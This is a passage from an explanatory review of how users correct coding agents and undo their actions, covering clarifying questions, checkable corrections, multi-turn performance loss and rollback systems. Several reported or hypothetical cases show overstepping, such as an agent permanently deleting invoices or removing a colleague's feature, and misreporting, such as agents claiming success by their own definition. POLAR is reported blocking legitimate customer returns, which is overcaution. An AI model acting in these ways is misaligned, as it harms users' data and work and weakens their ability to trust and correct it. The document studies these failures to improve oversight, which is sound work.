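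SWE-chat and Anthropic probably count different things. SWE-chat's example of a clarifying question uses a tool that lets Claude Code pause and offer the user a set of answers, and its count appears to rest on that tool. A count of tool use would miss a question the agent asks in ordinary text at the end of its turn, such as "Should I archive these or delete them?" Anthropic instead had Claude classify why it had stopped.

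| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

This is a broad idea of asking. Someone who sends an agent a missing password has not cleared up any ambiguity in the request.

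How often agents ask questions also depends on the task. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In SWE-chat, agents asked in 6.8% of turns after a request to write or change code, compared with 2.7% after a request to explain or test it. A collection with many small requests, such as saving changes or explaining a file, will therefore have a low average rate of questions. SWE-chat also includes many expert nitpickers, who may leave agents less to ask about.

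A change over time is less likely to explain the gap. Anthropic's data come from late 2025 and early 2026 and SWE-chat's from January to September 2026, but the rate of questions in SWE-chat stayed about level throughout. Applying one definition to both sets of logs would show how much of the gap is real.

The disagreement is smaller than it appears for vague instructions. Even in Anthropic's broad count, only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, though offering a choice between approaches can also reveal an unstated assumption. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous and presents the result as a sign that Claude limits its own autonomy, but adds that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

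A user may not have answered every question that appears in a log. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code: Anatomy of a Misfeature*, describes a version released on 1 July 2026 that gave users about 60 seconds to reply before the agent could continue without them. A user who stepped away could have returned to find the agent working from its own guess.

### Who recovers from trouble

Some users are much better than others at getting an agent back on course. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each one and rated the user's expertise in the task. It also identified sessions that had run into trouble, meaning those with firm evidence of failure, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user.

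| Outcome of troubled sessions | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Success with firm evidence, such as passing tests | 4% | 15% |
| At least partial success | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

(The ranges in the last column cover other experienced groups as well. The 80–81% is for intermediate users upwards, and the 5–7% is for everyone but novices.)

Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough. The comparison adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software.

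The last row also supplies data that the public logs lack. A developer has nothing to publish from a session that ends with no code, so SWE-chat will mostly lack the novices who gave up.

The link between expertise and recovery is partly circular. Claude rated people as more expert if they gave precise directions, asked for the right checks and corrected the agent more than it corrected them. Someone who rescues a session by doing these things will look like an expert because of the rescue. Experts may also be more likely to run tests and save their work, which counted as evidence of firm success. The study shows that people who steer precisely recover more often, but it can't show how much of this comes from what they knew beforehand.

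Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not of programming. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert because they tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a Python program must enforce and catch a case that the program mishandles at the end of the month. The bookkeeper could likewise recover by recognising that the agent should not have deleted an unpaid invoice. A temporary assistant who did not know why the firm keeps unpaid invoices could watch all 340 deletions without noticing a mistake.

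## Why a reworded request works or fails

Suppose the bookkeeper sees that the agent has cleared out the wrong invoices and asks it to try again. The request had twelve possible readings, and the first result rules out one. If the bookkeeper can say only "not that" and the agent tries the other eleven in random order, it will need six more tries on average, since (1 + 2 + … + 11) / 11 = 6. If the agent loses track of the rejected readings and picks at random from all twelve each time, it will need twelve more on average.

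The bookkeeper can shorten the search by settling some of the three choices in the message.

| What the bookkeeper writes | Readings left | Average number of further tries |
|---|---|---|
| "Not that" | 11 | 6 |
| "By old I meant paid" | 4 | 2.5 |
| "By old I meant paid, and archive them" | 2 | 1.5 |
| "By old I meant paid, archive them, and only in my folder" | 1 | 1 |

This calculation treats all the readings as equally likely and assumes the bookkeeper can restore the files after each try. A real agent would probably guess better than chance, but each wrong guess could delete more files. The last message takes a few seconds to type, but to write it, the bookkeeper has to know that the agent made three choices. A display that lists the agent's assumptions could show this.

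### Nine messages about one defect

In the SWE-chat logs, users pushed back in almost half of their prompts, and many of these amount to "not that". In *Repair as Representational Work*, Sato (2026) examined 18 published accounts of working with AI, 13 of them about building software. Only one included a complete record of the user's messages, a log of 195 entries by a development manager named Zimin.

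Nine consecutive messages in Zimin's log concern one defect, a list selection that disappeared when the user did something in the panel next to it. Seven briefly report that the problem is still there, one describes exactly when it happens, and the last reports that it is gone. Only the description gave the agent new information about the defect. In another run of eleven messages, nine were nearly identical reports of failure.

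The description came three turns before the fix, and the message just before the fix added nothing new, so Sato does not credit the description with solving the problem. The agent may have needed several attempts to use it, or may have found the fault just by trying again. Zimin was the most technically experienced person in the collection, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the repetition. Sato suggests that users in this position have run out of ways to describe how one failed attempt differs from the last.

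### Conditions that can be checked

Sato argues that a correction is more likely to work if it includes a checkable condition, meaning a requirement that anyone could use to judge the next result without asking the user anything else. For example, "No unpaid invoice should leave my folder" is checkable because anyone can count the unpaid invoices, while "It's still broken" contains no such condition.

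The argument depends mainly on four cases.

| What the user sent | Checkable? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A wireframe, or layout drawing, of an interface | Yes, it fixed the columns and the position of the navigation | A satisfactory result within two attempts, after six text prompts had failed |
| A picture of a game board | No, it showed a position but not what should be true of it | The system could not reliably locate the positions on the board |
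| A request for a fix and a test to confirm it | Yes, the fix had to pass the test | The system fixed a defect that had survived repeated corrections |
| The same error message, pasted in again | No, it did not say what a correct result would be | The attempts were unproductive |

One picture worked and one failed, and the same is true of the text messages, so adding a picture doesn't determine whether a request works. Users also don't have to put the condition into words. Zimin once kept a working copy of a file, sent it with the broken version, and asked the system to compare them and fix the difference.

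Some classifications are debatable. An agent that writes both the fix and the test can misunderstand the defect the same way in both. Error messages can be very useful, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues found with bug reports, but resending the same one doesn't tell the agent why its last fix was wrong.

The evidence is also thin. People wrote these accounts afterwards and chose what to include. The founder of a wireframing tool wrote the wireframe story, so he had a reason to publish a success. Sato alone selected the cases and did the main coding. A second analyst checked six of them, but the accounts describe what happened after each message, and a coder who knew that a message had worked might have judged it more checkable. Sato recommends repeating the coding with the outcomes hidden. Until someone does, the four cases give good reason to try checkable conditions but don't prove that they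 work better.

### Advice that users could not act on

Users sometimes receive the information they need for a repair but can't turn it into a request. Sato calls this an integration bottleneck and describes two clear cases.

A graphic designer named Sajor, who could not code, asked developer friends to review an application she had built with AI. One suggested adding descriptive class names, which are labels for parts of a web page. Sajor passed this on to the AI tool, which made the change. Another comment was that the styling was "inlined", meaning the instructions for the page's appearance were mixed with its content. Sajor could not tell whether the problem was in the code or in the way she had uploaded it, so she did nothing.

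The first suggestion was an instruction, while the second was a diagnosis, so someone still had to decide what to do about it. Sajor could perhaps have pasted the comment into the tool and asked whether it mattered. A current agent might well have handled that, so part of the obstacle may be that users don't think to pass on a comment they don't understand.

In the second case, a beginner named Colban asked the tool for an email service, and it also installed a second sign-in library, which conflicted with the existing one. She had access to the code but could not read it, so she could not find what had broken or say what to change, and she rebuilt the project three times.

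Sato presents the bottleneck as a candidate for further study, since it rests on two people's own accounts of what they were unable to do. It does suggest that an agent should report a problem by proposing a correction and asking about it. If the agent asks, "I chose invoices by date. Should I choose them by whether they are paid?", the bookkeeper only has to answer, rather than work out a correction from "The filter compares invoice date with fiscal year start."

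### Corrections spread over several messages

A clear correction can still fail because of what happened earlier in the conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete requests into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. One request is an arithmetic problem about a boy who needs 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, while 2 melt every 15 minutes. The split version opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and gives the numbers later.

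Over more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower when the request arrived in pieces over several turns than when the model got it all at once. Models kept 95% of their original performance when all the pieces arrived together as a list, so the wording of the pieces does not explain the drop.

The models mostly became less consistent, not less able. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and measured unreliability as

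U = P₉₀ − P₁₀

where P₉₀ is the score at the 90th percentile of those runs and P₁₀ the score at the 10th. Unreliability more than doubled when the request came in pieces, while the best-case score, P₉₀, fell by only 16%. Models tended to guess the missing details, give a full answer too early, and then rely on that answer after later messages had shown it to be wrong.

Repeating the requirements recovered some of the lost performance, but not all of it. The table below gives average scores on four of the six kinds of task.

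| How the user gave the requirements | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original request, all at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece at a time, repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece at a time, then all of them at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In both the second and last rows, the model eventually receives every requirement in a single message. The last row is 14 to 18 points lower, and the main difference is that the conversation is already full of the model's premature answers. A user whose agent keeps making mistakes may therefore do better to start a new conversation with one complete request than to add another correction to the old one.

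Newer models can also have trouble when a user starts with a vague request and adds requirements later. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-INTERACT*, converted 75 coding tasks into sessions with a simulated user who starts vaguely, inspects the agent's work and adds or corrects requirements. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when given complete instructions and 26.7% in these sessions. GPT 5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. Of the causes of failure that a language model identified, about a third were forgotten requirements and another third were technical mistakes.

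Receiving corrections gradually explains only part of that fall. When the simulated user was plainer and gave more information at once, both models solved 29.3% of the tasks. When the same model played the fussier user, GPT 5.5 solved 25.3% and Opus 22.7%. Most of the fall must come from other differences between the two set-ups. In some failures, the simulated user never mentioned a requirement.

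Models don't always perform much worse when a question arrives in pieces. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which tested models that answer from retrieved documents, found at least one that kept nearly all its performance. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, reduced the loss in performance by having a separate component rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions before the model received them.

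*SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of changing a request separately from the effect of an agent's earlier attempts. Coding agents read a full history of instructions before writing any code, and every history ended with the same requirements. Some histories stated the requirements once, while others began with a different rule and later replaced or cancelled it. Agents succeeded in 78.8% of runs with the direct request and 78.7% with the other histories, so on average a superseded instruction made almost no difference when the agent had not yet acted on it.

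Individual results were less stable. In 35 of 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct request, it failed with at least one of the four equivalent histories. In one of these cases, the agent kept its old behaviour for a missing password or key even though a later message had replaced that behaviour. Chance could account for much of the 35, because an agent that fails at random 10% of the time will fail at least once in four attempts about 34% of the time. The study also used only five tasks.

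### Whether a correction lasts

An agent may apply a correction and later undo it. In one of Sato's accounts, a user named Elgali told a tool to store amounts of money as whole numbers, which avoids rounding errors. The tool did so but dropped the rule when it regenerated the code. Elgali understood little of the code but noticed the change because fractional amounts had appeared.

Sato tested whether regenerating code is enough to cause this in 20 trials with Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 in July 2026. Sato had each model write a small shopping-cart program, then told it to store all money as whole numbers of the smallest unit, such as cents. Sato next asked for an unrelated feature, and finally for the full program. The models still followed the rule in all 15 trials that Sato could judge, including seven in which the model had rewritten the entire program to add the feature. They also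 followed it in all eight trials that could be judged in a second version of the test, in which Sato asked the model to reorganise the program.

In two of the other trials, the model said it had kept the rule but did not show the program, so the result could not be judged. With only 15 successes, the true rate of loss could be as high as 18%. The test was also easy. The program had at most about 100 lines, the rule was given in its own message, and the final check came two messages later. Elgali's project was longer and more complicated, so the trials show only that rewriting a short program does not by itself make these models lose a rule.

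Longer conversations create more chances for a later change to break something that already worked. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models 542 small programming tasks, each spread over eight messages. The first message asked for a program, and later ones asked for changes such as checking the input or accepting numbers typed as text. The researchers reran the original tests after every message. For 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, the final program passed fewer of those tests than the first one did.

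In a sample of 384 failures, 55.7% came from new code conflicting with an earlier requirement, and 21.1% came from lost context. Most often, a new check was too strict and rejected input that the program was supposed to accept. The smaller share from lost context may be why reminding models of all their earlier requirements did not help every model.

Running the old tests after each change did help all six models. If the program passed fewer tests than before, the model went back to its last working version and got one more try. This raised the final pass rate from 75.8% to 87.9% for DeepSeek-V3, and from 31.6% to 47.3% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the gain is built in, because the tests used to choose between versions also produced the final score. The models are also old, but the method doesn't depend on the model's memory.

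*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents by saving their work partway through a task and continuing from that point twice, once undisturbed and once after a change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the undisturbed runs and 25% of the changed ones, and Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 62% and 18%. Corrective feedback and revised goals are only two of the twelve kinds of change, which also include edits by colleagues and tools that stop working as before. The changed runs also had to pass extra checks, so the drop overstates the harm a user's correction does.

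One of their cases shows why the old tests may not be enough. A colleague had added a feature to a project while the agent was working on it. The agent used the feature at first, then removed it while fixing the original problem. All 39 original tests passed because none of them covered the colleague's work. The bookkeeper's agent could likewise archive exactly the right invoices but remove a colleague's new folder in the process.

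Huang and colleagues also tried to help five of the systems by announcing the change, showing them the current state of the project and removing the conversation from before the change. Together, these measures raised by 6 to 9 points the share of cases in which an agent succeeded both with and without the change. Removing the old conversation helped most in four of the five systems, which is another reason to think a fresh start can help.

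### A ledger of accepted constraints

Sato proposes that agents keep a ledger of the constraints a user has accepted, which would meet four requirements.

| Requirement | In the invoices example |
|---|---|
| An entry begins when the user confirms that a result satisfies it | The bookkeeper looks in the archive and confirms that it holds only paid invoices |
| Each entry comes with a check | Count the unpaid invoices in the archive, which should be zero |
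| The system reports a violation in terms the user can observe | "Three unpaid invoices are now in the archive" |
| The user can edit or retire an entry and see when it began | The bookkeeper drops the rule when the firm changes its practice |

Most tools record what a user says, but Sato's first requirement is that the ledger record a state the user has seen and approved, because in accounts like Elgali's a later change undid something that had already been right. The third requirement is for people who can't read code. With it, Elgali would have learned of the lost rule without having to spot it.

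Sato compared the four requirements with the documentation of ten features in existing products and two research prototypes, and found none that met them all. The product features mostly give the model instructions or notes to read. None pairs a rule with a check or warns the user when a later result breaks it. Sato did not test the products, though, and nobody has built the ledger.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), who present the system *TellOnce*, first measured how often agents follow users' past corrections. They tested six models on 19 coding tasks drawn from real sessions, using 29 preferences such as cleaning up temporary files.

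| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing about past corrections | 31.6% |
| A memory system that retrieves past corrections | 42.5% |
| Written rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All the written rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit conditions and checks | 70.1% |

Access to a rule clearly helped, but agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it. Adding conditions and checks to the rules raised compliance by 16 points over the same rules in plain text. In later tests with simulated users, the complete system produced fewer violations than the alternatives, although GPT-5.6 Sol still violated 39% of preferences on one benchmark.

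TellOnce creates a rule when the user corrects the agent, whereas Sato's ledger creates one when the user approves a result. When a check fails, TellOnce makes the agent revise its work, while Sato's ledger mainly informs the user. If TellOnce's rule doesn't match what the user meant by the correction, its check may enforce the wrong behavior.

If an agent keeps notes between sessions, users may have to correct its notes as well as correct it in conversation. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied agents that save users' claims and rely on them later. When the user took a claim back in conversation, the rate of later failures fell only from 36% to 34% in one agent and from 38% to 35% in the other. Two messages telling the agent to edit its notes lowered the rate from 35% to 30% and from 37% to 31%.

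### Compass and railway tracks

After enough failed corrections, people may try to prevent every misunderstanding in advance. For *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), Petridis, Liu and colleagues asked 16 professionals who were early AI adopters to write two briefs for the same long project, one for a colleague and one for an AI system. The participants gave colleagues the goal and room to explore, like handing someone a compass, but wrote exhaustive instructions for the AI, which the researchers compare to laying railway tracks.

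One participant's brief for an AI contained everything in the colleague's version, plus a long note. The note required a daily report on five points, asked the AI to explore as widely as it saw fit, and told it "Never make assumptions". No agent could obey that last instruction, because every brief leaves something out.

The participants gave several reasons for the difference. They expected AI to follow the letter of an instruction but miss its purpose, to keep going when it should stop, and to lack background that a colleague would have. They also felt free to give AI far more to read. One said they would not hand a person 5,000 files, since a colleague's attention is limited.

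Stating limits is sensible, but trying to cover everything can make results worse. *What Prompts Don't Say* found that models did worse when one prompt contained every requirement. Sato also cites an evaluation by Gloaguen and colleagues in which coding agents tended to succeed less often when given a file of standing instructions. A user whose agent misread one word should therefore explain that word rather than add rules about everything else.

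Petridis and colleagues did not run any of the briefs, so their study shows what people believe about AI, not which brief works better. They suggest that an agent should produce a rough draft early, try the whole job once on a small scale, and check with the user when something is ambiguous. Users would then correct a rough first attempt instead of trying to foresee every mistake.

### Goals that form after the first result

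A rough draft may also change what the user wants. For *DuetUI*, a system in which a person and an agent build an interface together, Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people aged 20 to 27 design one interface for planning a trip and another for moving to a new city. The participants could use a chatbot, a tool that turned descriptions into working mock-ups, a notepad and a drawing canvas.

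All 12 participants revealed their goals in stages, starting with a basic request and deciding what to change after they saw the result. One said, "after I see something, I might have different ideas". Eleven also had trouble expressing what they wanted because they did not know what the AI could understand.

Participants had other details in mind from the start but didn't mention them. One asked for a way to bookmark posts and assumed this would include removing a bookmark. If the first version had no remove button, the participant might write "I also need a remove button" to correct the misunderstanding. "I also need" could also introduce a new wish, such as sorting the bookmarks by city, that a participant thought of only after seeing them.

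Goals probably change less in routine work than they did in the study, because designing an interface encourages people to explore and a mock-up is easy to replace. The bookkeeper presumably knew from the start that unpaid invoices should stay. But someone might decide to keep the largest clients' invoices in the folder only after seeing the new archive, and asking beforehand what "old" meant would not have revealed that.

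A reworded request can clarify the original instruction or change it for future work, and the difference affects what the agent should do with its earlier work. "By old I meant paid" means the agent chose the wrong files, so it should reconsider every invoice it has already handled. "From now on, keep the largest clients' invoices in the folder" changes only future work. A user can say which they mean in a few words, and an agent that can't tell has a good reason to ask.

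### What to put in a correction

A usable correction names the choice that was wrong, gives a condition that someone can check, and says what must stay unchanged. *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) includes a small example of how precision can help. Two simulated users asked the same agent to fix a bug in an astronomy program. One pointed out that the agent had put code in the wrong file and left an unrelated change behind, and the agent finished the job in four turns. The other kept making broad requests. The agent fixed the bug but also rewrote much of the program, and ten tests that had passed before now failed.

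That example comes from a single task with an older, small model. Over 11 tasks, the two kinds of user had similar success, so the example illustrates a risk but doesn't establish how common it is.

Once the deleted files are back, the bookkeeper could start a new conversation and write the following.

| Part of the message | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| "Move the paid invoices in my folder to the archive. Go by payment, not by date." | The agent keeps its old rule and changes something else |
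| "Afterwards, my folder should have no paid invoices and the archive no unpaid ones." | The agent reports success by its own definition |
| "Don't change the unpaid invoices or anything on the shared drive." | The agent gets the archive right but breaks something that was already correct |

A program can check the second and third parts against a list of changed files. But the bookkeeper would only think to mention the shared drive after learning that the agent had been there.

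## Undoing what the agent has done

The bookkeeper's corrected request guides the agent's next steps, but it doesn't restore a deleted invoice or recall any emails the agent has sent telling customers that their accounts are closed. Somebody has to repair these effects separately.

The first request matters less when the agent's actions are easy to undo. Suppose a bookkeeper types "clear out the old invoices" and the agent moves files to an archive, from which one click moves them back. The bookkeeper sees unpaid invoices there, realises that "old" should mean paid, reverses the move and tries again with a better instruction, having lost only a minute. If the agent had deleted the files, the bookkeeper would have learned the same thing but lost the invoices.

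Undo helps only after somebody notices the mistake. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a guess has a 5% chance of being wrong, a question takes one minute to answer, and the user notices half of all errors soon after the run.

| How long undo lasts | Loss from an error noticed soon | Loss from an error noticed late | Average loss per guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no undo | 10 min | 60 min | 1.75 min |
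| An hour | 1 min | 60 min | 1.53 min |
| Several months | 1 min | 10 min | 0.28 min |

The agent does better to guess than to ask only if the user can still undo the work when someone notices the mistake. For the bookkeeper, that could be weeks later, so an undo that lasts an hour barely helps, and the agent should still ask.

### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by what it takes to undo them. It distinguishes the agent's context (the text the agent is working from) from the state of the outside world. A program can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but the outside world may be harder to restore.

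| Class | Definition | In the invoices example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action leaves the world unchanged | Reading the dates on the invoices |
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Moving an invoice to the archive |
| Compensable | Nothing restores the earlier state, but a further action makes the outcome acceptable | Telling a customer by email that the account is closed, which a second email can correct |
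| Irreversible | No further action makes the outcome acceptable, or the cost is prohibitive | Permanently deleting the only copy of an unpaid invoice |

Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" only for actions that change nothing. Elsewhere in computing, the word describes any action that has the same effect no matter how often it is repeated. Setting an invoice's status to "archived" is idempotent in this broader sense, although it changes the record.

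Whether an action can be undone depends partly on its surroundings. Deleting the only copy of an invoice is normally irreversible, but if the drive keeps deleted files for 30 days, the firm can restore it within that time. A firm can therefore make an agent's mistakes easier to undo without changing the agent. Zhai and colleagues recommend making actions reversible by default, adding ways to compensate for those that are not, and leaving irreversible steps until late in the job. The bookkeeper's agent could archive the invoices now and delete them after a month if nobody has complained.

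### What a late change of mind must cost

The paper's first formal result concerns a revision that arrives after the agent has started work. The minimum cost of each earlier action that conflicts with the revised request depends on its class:

- An idempotent action costs nothing to undo.
- A reversible action costs whatever its inverse costs, which is usually little.
- A compensable action has a cost above zero that no algorithm can avoid.
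- An irreversible action makes it impossible to satisfy the revised request in full.

The result follows directly from the definitions and adds little to them, but it is a useful reminder that a more capable model doesn't remove the work of undoing an agent's actions. An agent that has wrongly emailed 30 customers has to send 30 corrections, however well it plans.

Zhai and colleagues also define a task's reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of the available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They infer that a run of n actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions with unavoidable costs. This doesn't follow, because ρ doesn't depend on how often the agent uses each tool. An agent with ten tools, one of which deletes files permanently, has a ratio of 0.9 whether it deletes 340 invoices or none.

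The second result concerns how far back to go. The total cost of a revision is the cost of compensation plus the work thrown away:

Adaptation cost = compensation + discarded work

Under the paper's assumptions, the lowest-cost place to resume is just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. Going further back discards good work, while resuming later leaves the conflicting action in place. The proof assumes that going further back never reduces either cost, and that reversible actions never make the earlier part of a run unusable.

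The theorem compares only points at which to cut the run, but repairing selected actions can take less work. Suppose the agent has emailed 40 customers, one at a time, to say that their accounts are closed, but the 5th, 20th and 33rd have not paid. Cutting the run before the 5th email means compensating for 36 emails, when three corrections would be enough.

The second assumption also causes problems for the bookkeeper. Moving an unpaid invoice to the archive is reversible, so a search for only compensable and irreversible conflicts misses it. The agent then has to notice, while making its new plan, that some invoices are in the wrong place.

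### Absorbing a revision

Zhai and colleagues turned the theorem into a method called the Revision Absorber. The program checks for a new user message after every event in the run. When it finds one, it does the following.

1. It goes through the record from the start and asks a language model whether each compensable or irreversible action still fits the revised request. It stops at the first that does not.
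2. It works through everything from that action onwards, reversing or compensating for each action where possible. A separate fallback handles irreversible ones.
3. It cuts the agent's context back to the same point, and the agent makes a new plan from the current state of the world.

In one test, the user changed an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue after the agent had sent a proposal. The Absorber kept the eight earlier steps, compensated for the proposal, and replanned the rest.

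That test comes from StreamBench, which simulates three jobs of 12 to 15 steps: planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. The revision came immediately after the agent's first compensable action and contradicted it. A language model scored the results from 1 to 5. The table gives average scores for DeepSeek-V3, an older model.

| What the agent did | Quality | Steps discarded | Total steps | Tokens |
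|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had the revised request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 18.0 | 77,100 |
| Undid everything and restarted | 3.17 | 11.41 | 30.2 | 116,600 |
| Used the Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 | 27.6 | 136,800 |
| Received the revision and carried on | 2.78 | 0 | 28.2 | 137,000 |
| Ignored the revision | 1.99 | 0 | 22.9 | 110,000 |

The Absorber did about as well as a full restart and discarded about a fifteenth as many steps. But it took only 9% fewer steps in total and used 17% more tokens. It discarded so few steps largely because the revision arrived right after the conflict, when there was only one step to undo. In a simulation without a real language model, the Absorber discarded about two steps when the revision came very late, compared with nearly eight for a restart.

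Rolling back helped most when the revision imposed a limit, such as a maximum budget. The Absorber then scored 2.72, compared with 1.92 for an agent that carried on. The scores were closer, at 2.93 and 2.72, when the user replaced one requirement with another, as the bookkeeper does with "by old I meant paid". The gap disappeared when the user only added something.

The method also depends on the model's ability to make a new plan. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the Absorber scored 2.07, ignoring the user scored 2.08, and restarting scored 2.48. The tools were all simulated, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a real customer would accept a second email as a correction.

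### Checkpoints that agents use themselves

The Absorber needs to know how to undo each action. A checkpoint avoids this by saving the earlier state so that it can be restored. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's context and workspace files each time the model makes a decision.

The agent decides when to go back. If it thinks it can't make further progress, it picks an earlier checkpoint from a list and writes a note about what it has learned. The program restores the files and the context, then adds the note. It reads the earlier steps from the log instead of running them again, so it does not repeat a web request made before the checkpoint.

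In one test, an agent had to repair an astronomy program and make a catalogue of image files. Six of the files were deliberately faulty, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. It ran the catalogue tool with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six with valid images.

| Approach | What happened | Requirements met, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | The agent made new faulty files, but their contents did not match the originals | 9 of 10 |
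| Restart | Each attempt recovered the originals but lost the finished repairs, and none of the 26 attempts met every requirement | 8 of 10 |
| AgentRewind | The agent returned to just before the catalogue step, kept its repairs and avoided the setting that had done the damage | 10 of 10 |

Across 82 engineering tasks, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Every part of the system mattered.

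| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Restoring the context but not the files was worse than never rewinding, presumably because the agent then worked from an outdated description of the files. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

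The main test also gave the agent help that the bookkeeper's agent would not have. After each submission, a program sent the agent a message naming the first requirement it had failed to meet. An agent that has misread "old" gets no such message and has no reason to go back.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a method called rollback-induced reflection in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*. A reviewing model examines the run when the agent asks or when a scheduled review is due, so noticing trouble doesn't depend on the agent alone. The more doubtful the run looks, the sooner the next review comes. If the reviewer decides to go back, a selector narrows the search to the part of the run that probably caused the failure, then picks the latest checkpoint from which the agent can avoid that failure.

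The method also filters what the agent remembers. It keeps the goal, facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and an analysis of the latest failure. It leaves out claims about the current state, since undoing the agent's actions may have made them false. After the program has moved the 28 unpaid invoices back out of the archive, the invoices agent could still remember that payment dates are in the accounts ledger, but it should discard the claim that the invoices are in the archive.

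Yu and colleagues tested this on household tasks in a text-based game, simulated science experiments and general research questions. For each of three models, average success was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than with the best alternative. On the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, the full method succeeded in 76.8% of cases, compared with 70.5% for reflection without rollback and 69.4% for rollback without reflection. The full method rolled back only about once per task.

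Scheduled reviews can catch a failure the agent missed, but a reviewer that misreads "old" the same way the agent did will find nothing wrong.

### What a user needs from rollback

Both systems mainly help an agent recover from failures in its own work. A version for the bookkeeper would have to differ in several ways.

| Question | The research systems | The bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the return? | The agent or a reviewing model | The user, even after the agent has reported success |
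| How does the list describe each checkpoint? | By the agent's steps or state | By its effects, such as "before the first invoice left your folder" |
| What goes back? | Everything after the checkpoint | The unpaid invoices and those from the shared drive |
| What does the agent remember? | A model's account of what went wrong | The user's correction, "old means paid" |
| When is the return possible? | During the run | Weeks or months later |

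Restoring everything is especially risky when other people use the same files. AgentRewind reverses later changes and removes files created since the checkpoint, which is reasonable in a workspace that only the agent uses. On the shared drive, the same operation could remove an invoice that a colleague added after the run. Rollback therefore needs its own preview that lists the files it would restore, replace or remove. It should also keep the current version so that the user can reverse a mistaken rollback. The spreadsheet add-in Pista keeps the current version when a user changes an earlier step.

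The user also needs to know what a rollback hasn't reversed. AgentRewind can't reverse a network request or anything else outside the workspace. If the bookkeeper's agent has archived invoices and emailed customers, rollback may restore all the files while 40 customers still believe their accounts are closed. A screen that shows "restored" should also list those emails and offer to draft corrections.

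### Showing the way back before approval

A user can make a better decision about an action after seeing how to undo it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works out a possible sequence of undo steps before the agent acts. Experts first write rules about which tools reverse or compensate for which others. When the agent proposes a change, the system searches these rules backwards for a way to undo it.

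Each undo step gets a score from 0 to 1. A step that exactly reverses an action gets a score equal to the experts' confidence in the rule, while one that only compensates for it loses points for whatever the user would not get back. Irreversible actions and effects on the outside world score 0. The whole sequence, π, gets the score of its weakest step, u:

φ(π) = min φ(u)

If moving the invoices back scores 1 but a customer email scores 0, the whole job scores 0. In the main experiment, POLAR blocked any change that scored below 0.80.

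The experiment used simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. POLAR improved the average result in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and business. It helped four of six models with the airline tasks but made five of six worse at the shop tasks, where it blocked returns and exchanges. Those actions are irreversible, but customers may have legitimately wanted them.

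Even the airline gains may not have come from finding ways to undo changes. In a separate test, a version that recognised only exact reversals gained about as much as the full system. The airline rules contained no exact reversals, and this version was refusing nearly every change.

The undo sequence therefore seems more useful as information for the user than as grounds for automatic refusal. An approval screen could offer the bookkeeper a choice:

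| Proposed action | How to undo it |
|---|---|
| Move 340 invoices to the archive | Move them back to their original folders |
| Delete 340 invoices permanently | No known way |

The second column could lead the bookkeeper to choose the archive without first thinking about what "clear out" means. But Kang and colleagues did not test such a screen with people, and POLAR does not run the undo steps to see whether they work. If a rule is wrong, the screen could show an action as reversible when it isn't. Where the action allows it, a dry run on one copied file would be better evidence that it can be undone.

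### Two deletions and their backups

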